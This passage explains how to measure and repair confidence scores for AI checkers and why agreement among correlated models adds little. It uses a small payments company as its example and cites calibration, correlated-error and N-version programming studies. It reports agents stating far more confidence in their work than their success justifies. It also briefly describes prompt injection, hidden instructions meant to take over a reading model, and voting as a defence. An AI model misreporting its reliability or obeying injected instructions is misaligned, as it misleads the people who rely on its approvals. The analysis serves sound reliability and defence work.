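The weighted average here is (20 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.06 + 300 × 0.03) / 400, or about 0.036. The result depends on where the company draws the boundaries between groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that a different grouping can change which of two methods looks better.

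The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-y_i)^2 .$$

| Score | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 0.0004 |
| 0.98 | Wrong | 0.9604 |
| 0.60 | Right | 0.1600 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 0.3600 |

These four requests have a Brier score of 0.37, and most of it comes from the one confident mistake. If a request is right with probability *p*, the expected squared difference between its score *s* and the outcome is (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *s* = *p*. A checker therefore can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating.

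The Brier score mixes ranking and calibration, and it can look excellent just because errors are rare. For example, the constant score of 0.98 described earlier gets 0.0196 when 98% of requests are right. It helps to split the score into parts. With *ȳ* for the overall share of right requests, and every request again given its group's average score,

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_m\tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_m\tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{acc}_m-\bar y)^2}_{\text{separation}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base rate}} .$$

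For the 400 requests, this gives 0.001 − 0.010 + 0.100 = 0.091. A constant score would get 0.100, so this checker is only slightly better than no checker.

The *risk–coverage curve* shows what happens as the company moves its threshold *t*. It consists of the points

$$\bigl(\text{coverage}(t),\ \text{error rate}(t)\bigr)\quad\text{for every threshold } t,$$

with both quantities as defined earlier. For the same 400 requests:

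| Threshold | Coverage | Errors without review | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 75% | 18 of 300 | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 87.5% | 28 of 350 | 8.0% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 37 of 380 | 9.7% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 45 of 400 | 11.3% |

The owner can probably use this measure more directly than the other three, since it shows how many more mistakes she accepts for each cut in her workload. Six errors in a hundred is still far too many for supplier payments. A threshold of 0.99 might lower the error rate, but the table can't show that because it groups all scores above 0.90 together.

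### Repairing a miscalibrated score

The company corrects raw scores with a fitted function. It fits the function on past requests that it did not use to build the checker, then tests it on a separate set of requests.

*Temperature scaling* has one adjustable number, the temperature *T*. For a yes-or-no score, it first converts the score into log-odds, then divides by *T*, and then converts back:

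$$z=\ln\frac{s}{1-s},\qquad s'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}} .$$

The company picks the *T* that makes the known outcomes most probable, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln s'_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-s'_i)\bigr].$$

Suppose this gives *T* = 2. A raw score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, which gives 7 to 1, or a repaired score of 0.875. A raw 0.60 becomes 0.55. A score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 at any temperature, so the method can't correct the score if requests scored 0.50 are right only 30% of the time. *Platt scaling*, an older method, can correct it because it also adds a constant to the log-odds.

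Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. For an image classifier with 100 categories, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing which category the classifier chose. On a set of news articles where the ECE was already 0.85%, it raised the ECE slightly, to 0.91%.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower repaired score. Among all functions *f* that never decrease, it finds the one that minimises

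$$\sum_i\bigl(f(s_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

In practice, it takes the share of right requests at each raw score and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order.

| Raw score | Right, of 50 | Share right | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Requests scored 0.95 were right less often than those scored 0.90, so the method pools the two groups and gives both a score of 0.86. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data than temperature scaling and is risky at the top of the scale. If the 40 highest-scoring requests all happened to be right, it would give them a score of 1.00.

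Neither method adds information. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the requests, so the AUROC stays the same, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an extreme case from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.293, which is worse than chance. Isotonic regression brought the calibration error below 0.001, which would have ranked first in a comparison based on calibration error alone. But it did so only by making the score nearly constant, with an AUROC of 0.498.

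Repairing the score also changes which requests pass an existing threshold. At *T* = 2, requests with a raw score of 0.98 no longer pass a threshold of 0.95, so the company has to repair the score before it sets thresholds.

### Why a good average says little about payments

The requests that matter most are at the top of the scale, where errors are too rare to count. Suppose the company checks 200 past payments that all scored 0.999. If that score is accurate, it will find at least one error 18% of the time. If the true figure is only 0.99, it will find no errors 13% of the time. Exactly one error would be unsurprising in either case, with a probability of 16% or 27%. With 3,000 payments the expected numbers of errors are 3 and 30, which are easy to tell apart, but a small company would take years to collect that many. (A later section covers what a run with no failures can prove.)

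If a system gives outputs a score of 0.999 when only 99% of them are correct, the mismatch adds at most 0.009 to its expected calibration error (ECE). Most researchers would call an ECE of 0.009 excellent, but the expected loss on a $10,000 payment is $100 instead of $10.

Mixing classes of action can hide poor ranking as well as poor calibration. Suppose the company has records of 900 refunds that scored 0.99, with 9 errors, and 100 payments to changed bank accounts that scored 0.50, with 50 errors. The score is perfectly calibrated for each class, and its AUROC over all 1,000 requests is 0.90. Among the payments to changed accounts, however, the AUROC is 0.5, since they all have the same score. The score reflects only the risk of such payments as a class, which the owner already knew, so it can't help her find the forged ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore also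 calculates AUROC within each task, comparing only attempts at the same task that have reached the same step.

Mixing the early and late steps of a task can also hide errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on 300 questions that required it to search for evidence. At each step the agent estimated its chance of reaching the right answer. Over all steps the ECE was 0.125, but the estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Fitting isotonic regression to all steps together cut the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, and in a payments agent the late steps are the ones just before it sends the money.

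All of these repairs also assume that future requests resemble past ones. Forgers can change their methods after the company has calibrated its score.

### How well calibrated current models are

On short questions, the best models do fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models by asking each of them 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of known texts, and facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite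 came last with 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone.

No method of scoring is best for every model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* compares several, and the table shows two of its models.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash: AUROC | Gemini 3.5 Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.6: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.882 | 0.138 | 0.895 | 0.036 |
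| Agreement among ten samples | 0.909 | 0.053 | 0.865 | 0.132 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.893 | 0.074 | 0.868 | 0.164 |

In these figures from *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), asking Sonnet for a number works better than sampling it ten times, while sampling works better for Gemini.

Confidence scores are often least reliable when they are highest. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs, and almost all of them had their largest calibration errors at the highest confidence levels. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of just 0.008 at the top level, but even that is about the difference between a probability of 0.99 and one of 0.998. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave almost all its answers confidence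 scores between 90 and 100, so a threshold of 90 would filter out very few of them. The audit found many confident wrong answers under every grading method it used, though their exact share depended on the method.

Longer tasks produce much larger errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software repairs and then asked each model to estimate whether its own proposed repair was correct.

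| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, these AUROC values are imprecise, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70. But the overconfidence is too large to be explained by chance. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Platt scaling lowered the ECE of GPT's original estimates to 0.01, but the estimates still separated good repairs from bad ones only weakly.

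Waiting until the end of a task to estimate confidence helps only a little. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks were 77% confident on average at the halfway point, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. A more capable model doesn't necessarily give better estimates either. On the 300 search questions mentioned above, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more correctly than Qwen (72% against 66%), but its ECE was twice as high, at 0.248.

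Most requests to a payments agent are easy, so if 98% are legitimate, its average confidence can't be 40 points too high. These results are more relevant to the few hard requests, such as a convincing forgery.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Some of this overconfidence probably comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward for each result. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

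Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one copy with the right-or-wrong reward and another with a reward that subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence *q*:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2 .$$

If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, where the reward is *p*². The model therefore can't gain by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The researchers trained the model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several texts, and removed some of the necessary texts.

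| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model's calibration error (ECE) fell after training with the right-or-wrong reward, probably only because the model was right more often. Its Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are exactly what a model would get if it gave 100% confidence every time and was right 63% of the time. On the other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, its ECE rose.

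Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also found that right-or-wrong rewards make models too confident in wrong answers. They argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration push the model in conflicting directions, and propose separating the two. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns which answers earn the most reward, because the conflict arises during training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that rewards can also be designed to favour underconfidence. The payments company rents its model, so it has to correct the scores after training.

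### Uncertainty about the score itself

A repaired score is an estimate from a limited number of cases. In the first table, 282 of the 300 requests in the top group were right, which gives 0.94, with a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.97.

Composite scores add a complication because their components usually come from the same test cases. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, calculate intervals for scores that combine a system's accuracy, explainability and robustness. They draw 2,000 new samples from the test cases, with replacement, and recompute all the components on each sample. This shows whether an unusually easy sample that raises one component also raises the others.

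The first example applies this to a simulated agent with two checks. One check decides whether the agent may take an action, using facts such as the amount and the class of payee. The other verifies afterwards that the action matches what was authorised. The simulation had 1,000 episodes, about half of them with a fault, and 300 of these served as test cases. The checks scored 0.937 and 0.862, and the product was 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.31. Treating them as independent gave an interval from 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% too narrow. In a second example, with two credit-scoring models and a correlation of 0.71, the same assumption made the interval 23.6% too narrow.

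If *m* components contribute equally to the uncertainty and have an average correlation ρ, the formula is

$$\frac{\text{correct width}}{\text{width assuming independence}}=\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}\, .$$

Positive correlations therefore make the simple interval too narrow, and negative ones make it too wide. Sokolov and colleagues found both, and the sign of the correlation could change with the averaging formula or the way they disturbed the inputs to test robustness. In simulations where they knew the true value, 95% intervals calculated assuming independence contained it between 80% and almost 100% of the time. When they included the correlations, the range was 94% to 97%. A company can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin, because it wouldn't know in advance whether the interval was too narrow or too wide.

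Under the proposed rule, a system passes if its whole interval lies above the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and otherwise remains undecided. With a threshold of 0.77, the simulated agent would pass if the company assumed independence and remain undecided if it didn't.

The 0.808 measures how the pair of checks performed over 300 test cases, not the probability that any one action is right. Its interval shows only how much that figure would vary between samples of similar cases. If the test cases include no forged changes of bank details, adding more cases of the same kind will narrow the interval without making it any more relevant to the supplier's email.

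## What agreement between models adds

Three models approved each request in the payments example. Suppose each model is right 98% of the time. The value of their agreement depends on whether they tend to make mistakes on the same requests, which their individual accuracy doesn't show.

### Independent errors and shared errors

If the errors are independent, the chance that all three models are wrong about the same request is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. At 200 requests a month, this would happen about once in 52 years. Agreement would justify a trust score of 0.99999, and the expected loss on a $10,000 payment would be about 9 cents.

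Now suppose that all three models share 0.5 of their 2 percentage points of error, and the rest is independent. Each model is as accurate as before, but all three are now wrong together about once a month.

Let *e* be the error rate of each model and *c* the part that is shared. When there is no shared error, each model is wrong with probability *r* = (*e* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which is about 0.015 here. For a yes-or-no question and *n* models,

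$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{all } n \text{ agree})=\frac{c+(1-c)\,r^n}{c+(1-c)\,\bigl[r^n+(1-r)^n\bigr]} .$$

The numerator is at least *c* and the denominator is at most 1, so the result can never be lower than *c*.

| Models | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong, independent errors | The same, with 0.5 points shared | Requests on which all agree, with 0.5 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 100% |
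| 2 | 0.04% | 0.54% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 0.0009% | 0.52% | 95.6% |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 0.58% | 86.0% |

With shared errors, the expected loss on the $10,000 payment is $52 instead of 9 cents. The second model provides nearly all of the benefit, and agreement among ten models is slightly less reliable than agreement among three. A shared error always produces agreement, but any of the ten models can break agreement on a right answer by making its own mistake. Shared errors therefore make up a larger part of the cases where all ten agree.

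The company's threshold for an ordinary supplier payment was 0.995. Agreement among three models justifies a score of 0.9948, and adding more models would never raise it to the threshold.

### How often models make the same mistake

The 0.5 points are an assumption, but several studies have measured how much real models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another leaderboard, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both missed. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with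 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. According to the regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. A company that upgrades all three of its models should therefore expect the remaining errors to overlap more. This isn't a reason to choose weaker models, which make more errors in total and so may also make more errors together.

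Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers attract nearly all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates chance agreement separately for each question, from the errors of other models. This is fairer when comparing two models, but a good forgery is designed to make the wrong answer attractive, and if both models accept it, the company loses its money even if most other models would have accepted it too.

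A payment check has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The important figure is how often they are wrong on the same requests. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models. The models checked claims against evidence, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score, which leads to approval if it falls below a cut-off:

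$$Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i .$$

Here *W* is a component that all the models share, ε is specific to one model, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. For open models from different families, ρ was about 0.6. For repeated samples from a single model, the median ρ was 1.00, and a majority vote among three such samples gave almost no improvement.

In this framework, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a fixed limit as the number of models grows. With *p* for the accuracy of one model and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

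$$\text{limit}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

For *p* = 0.98 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is 0.4%, close to the 0.5% assumed above. But it is sensitive to ρ, rising from 0.009% at ρ = 0.3 to 1.1% at ρ = 0.8. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also proves that correlated errors give majority voting a limit of this kind. Li and Hai add that if errors are correlated on both good and bad proposals, no rule based only on the votes can reduce the expected loss to zero.

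These correlations come from test questions with known answers, and the method couldn't estimate ρ for models that approved or rejected nearly everything. A payments checker that approves 98% of requests is close to that case. The 0.4% is therefore plausible for the company but hasn't been measured there.

The correlation may also be higher for bad requests than for good ones. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence than expected, because a bad proposal may have fooled every model. This could easily happen with supplier emails. Errors on genuine invoices have many unrelated causes, such as a smudged scan or an unusual currency, but a forger tries to make the email convincing to any reader.

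### How many independent opinions a group is worth

Another way to express correlation is to convert a group of models into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses the standard formula for *n* votes whose errors have an average correlation ρ:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} .$$

In the previous section, correlation widened the intervals for composite scores by the square root of this denominator. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models provide less evidence than two independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the matching limit for variance, which approaches *p*(1 − *p*)ρ.

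*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. To check whether mistakes in the answer key could explain this, the researchers removed the 5.5% of questions whose listed answer they had flagged as one that might be wrong, but this changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Once they subtracted the average error on each question, the correlation between the remaining errors was close to 0. This matches the simple model above, in which an error has one part that every model shares and another that averages out.

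The correlation is even higher for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions about events with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. It was 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

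Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which accounts for part of the 0.77. If two forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.6, even if 60% was the best possible estimate. The study also used models that are now old. It is good evidence that three forecasts from these models provide much less information than three separate opinions would, but weak evidence for the exact figure.

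### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method relies on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers ran every version on the same million test cases.

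The programs were very good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the test cases, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many cases as expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. In a first analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the faults didn't come just from what one group of students had learned. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision.

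Supporters of N-version programming objected that better development methods would have prevented the common faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had concluded only that independence failed for this program, and that a later NASA study with 20 versions had also rejected independence. They also reported that a single version failed on average 0.0007 of the time, while three versions voting together failed 0.00004 of the time, or about 18 times less often. That was still dozens of times more often than the rate of about 0.000001 expected if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates.

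Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases that followed, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the failing programs failed on exactly the same cases as another program, sometimes one that a different agent had written in a different language.

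Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three. A single program failed 387 times on average and a group failed 131 times, so voting removed about two thirds of the failures. However, one program had failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs in a group with it would outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. Voting therefore removed mistakes that one program made alone, but did almost nothing when two programs in a group had the same fault. The most common fault, found in many programs, was using the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

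More testing can't show that errors are independent when joint failures are supposed to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The payments company likewise can't confirm a rate of 8 in a million, because it would expect only one joint failure in 52 years. But if it finds even one in the first year, it has good reason to reject the assumption of independence.

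### When the input itself is wrong

The shared errors so far were mistakes by the models or programs, but a forged email can mislead all three models even if they read every detail correctly. Better models wouldn't prevent this kind of error.

These cases count toward *c* in the formula above. If one in 200 requests contains a false document that looks genuine, *c* is at least 0.5% even if the models make no mistakes of their own. For payments to changed bank accounts, *c* could be much higher. In an earlier example, five of ten such payments were wrong although all ten had scored 0.98. If every model approves all ten, each payment still has a 50% chance of being wrong.

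The software experiments offer a close parallel, because every team worked from the same specification. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) found that the specification was the major cause of common faults in much of the early research. In one experiment with software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, it accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but left most of those that came from the specification. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote versions of a reactor protection program, and all the faults found by comparing the versions came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements.

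A company's own rules can cause shared errors in the same way. If a rule says that payments over $5,000 need the owner's approval but doesn't say whether the amount includes tax, three models may all settle on the same wrong reading.

Asking more models also can't make up for a document that none of them has. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Among the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two required a government resolution that the researchers hadn't supplied, one concerned a recent court ruling that the models hadn't learned about, and one contained an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

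### What voting and disagreement are good for

Voting still removes a large share of errors. The table shows the percentage of all requests in which a wrong answer gets through under different rules, again assuming each model is wrong 2% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, 0.5 points shared | Sent to review, with 0.5 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
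| Use one model | 2% | 2% | None |
| Follow the majority of three | 0.12% | 0.57% | None |
| Require two models to agree | 0.04% | 0.52% | 3.0% |
| Require three models to agree | 0.0008% | 0.50% | 4.4% |

Even when the models share errors, a majority vote of three models makes about 70% fewer mistakes than one model. This is a cheap improvement for $40 refunds, which are too small to justify paying for a phone call.

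Voting can also protect against an attack that works on only some models. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text to take control of the model that reads it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that committees of models have made AI judges more robust to such attacks. It also proves that if a majority of the models keep the same verdict under every small change to an input, the vote keeps it too. But it adds that models trained on overlapping data acquire common biases, so they cannot be fully independent.

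A single good model can be more accurate than a vote. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong, because the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and about 10 percentage points better than their average. A company that doesn't know which model is best for its own requests could still gain from a vote.

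They also infer that the models collectively know much more than the vote shows, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure doesn't support the inference, because each question had four options, and 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Part of the vote's disadvantage probably comes from giving all 15 models the same weight, even though their accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. *Diversity Matters* (2026) warns that weaker models can outvote stronger ones, especially when their errors are correlated. This would be a problem for the payments company if it added two cheap models to a good one and followed the majority.

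Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one is wrong. If they are equally accurate, disagreement raises the chance that the first model is wrong from 2% to 50%, while agreement lowers it only to 0.54%. In the example with shared errors, disagreement would expose about three quarters of the first model's mistakes, and about six requests a month would go to the owner.

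How often models disagree depends heavily on the task. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses three different models and accepts an answer if two of them agree. Two of the models disagreed on 4.1% of the examples in one task and 26.8% in another. At the higher rate, the owner of the payments company would have more than 50 requests a month to review.

The system's response to a disagreement also matters. Under majority voting, two models that missed the forgery would outvote the one that noticed it. The company can avoid this by sending the payment to review whenever any model objects. Knight and Leveson describe older systems that worked like this. The Airbus A310 had two programs to control its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals in the Gothenburg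 area, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

Bishop compares two such programs, which stop the system if they disagree, with three that vote. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, and all faulty programs fail in the same way, the pair has a 99% chance of being safe and the group of three has a 97% chance. The pair has this advantage only where stopping is safe. A supplier payment can usually wait a day, so a company probably gets more protection from two models that must agree than from three that vote.

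Companies can set an approval threshold between a simple majority and unanimity. Li and Hai calculated, for groups of three to nine votes, how many approvals would minimize the expected loss from wrong decisions. On questions they hadn't used for the calculation, these thresholds reduced the loss by about 16% compared with a majority vote. More than four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for which mistakes were worse, and the rest came from modelling the correlations. The worse a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection, the more approvals the rule should require.

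### Making a second check more independent

Buying the second model from a different company seems to help only a little. In the regressions by Kim and colleagues, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Li and Hai found no clear effect of being in the same model family after adjusting for ability and task, and neither did *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. Using a different company does protect against some other problems, such as an outage or a bad update.

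It is better to measure the overlap directly. The company can run each candidate model on past requests with known outcomes and count how often two of them are wrong on the same request. With *P* for the failure rates, Bishop uses the ratio

$$D=\frac{P(\text{A and B both fail})}{P(\text{A fails})\,P(\text{B fails})},$$

which is 1 for independent failures. In the example with shared errors, two models have a *D* of about 13. A small company may have too few known errors to estimate it, especially for forgeries.

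Tieman and Markou offer an indirect measure that needs no record of errors. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers of two models compress together. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space together than two unrelated ones. If *C* is the length after compression, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

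$$\text{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}} .$$

They then removed the part of this distance that came from how often each character occurred. The remainder is meant to show how differently the two models produce text, although the researchers infer this from the answers and didn't examine how the models were trained. Pairs with a larger distance made fewer of the same errors on ten unrelated sets of questions, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The correlation was modest, at −0.22, but negative on all ten sets. The excess of shared errors over chance was 48% smaller for the most different pairs than for the most similar ones, but it didn't disappear. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a system more reliable.

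Two checkers can also fail in opposite directions. Bishop describes a follow-up to the reactor protection experiment in which some faults in one program always produced a 1 and the matching faults in the other always produced a 0, so a matching pair could never cause the same wrong output. The payments company could imitate this by asking one model whether the invoice matches the order and another to look for reasons to reject it. The second model would probably raise more false alarms, but it would be less likely to approve the same bad payment.

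The second checker shouldn't see the first one's verdict before giving its own. Spiro cites research on human forecasters in which seeing other people's predictions made a group's opinions less diverse and could make its combined estimate worse. Examining the first model's reasoning afterwards can be useful. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* recommends this over counting answers, because checking the reasoning can expose a bad step that many models share.

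None of these changes helps if every checker relies on the same forged email. The second check then needs different evidence. Bishop notes that nuclear plants take a similar approach to safety, combining shutdown rods, boronated water and a concrete containment, which work in completely different ways. For the supplier's request, the company can compare the account number with its own file and then call the supplier.

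Suppose the call catches nine in ten of the errors that all the models share. The chance of a wrong payment then falls from about 0.5% to 0.05%, and the expected loss on a $10,000 payment falls from about $50 to $5. Adding seven more models instead would not have reduced either figure.

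## How the size and permanence of a loss set the confidence required

In the previous section's example, when three models with some shared errors agreed, their answer was still wrong 0.52% of the time. That error rate costs an average of 21 cents per $40 refund and $52 per $10,000 payment. To decide whether either loss is acceptable, the company has to compare it with the cost of checking.

### The cost rule

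Let *e* be the probability that an action is wrong and *c* the cost of a review. Let *L* be the *effective loss*, which is the loss from a wrong action after subtracting what the company can recover. Assume for now that the reviewer catches every mistake (a later section drops this assumption). Acting without review costs *eL* on average, and a review costs *c* every time, so the company should skip the review only if

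$$eL\le c,\quad\text{or}\quad e\le\frac{c}{L},\quad\text{which gives the threshold}\quad t=1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a review takes the owner five minutes and her time is worth $48 an hour, so *c* is $4. A $40 refund can go out without review if the chance of error is at most 10%, which means a threshold of 0.90. For an unrecoverable $10,000 payment, the limit is 0.04% and the threshold is 0.9996. When three models agree, their error rate of 0.52% is well below the first limit but 13 times the second.

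The rule goes back to Chow's work on pattern recognition, in which a machine could reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites Chow's 1970 paper for the result that it is optimal to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same rule to content moderation. A second model estimates the probability that the first one judged a post correctly, and the system sends the post to a person if this probability falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the cost of an undetected error and the cost of a human review, and the researchers calculate the review cost from the reviewers' time and hourly pay.

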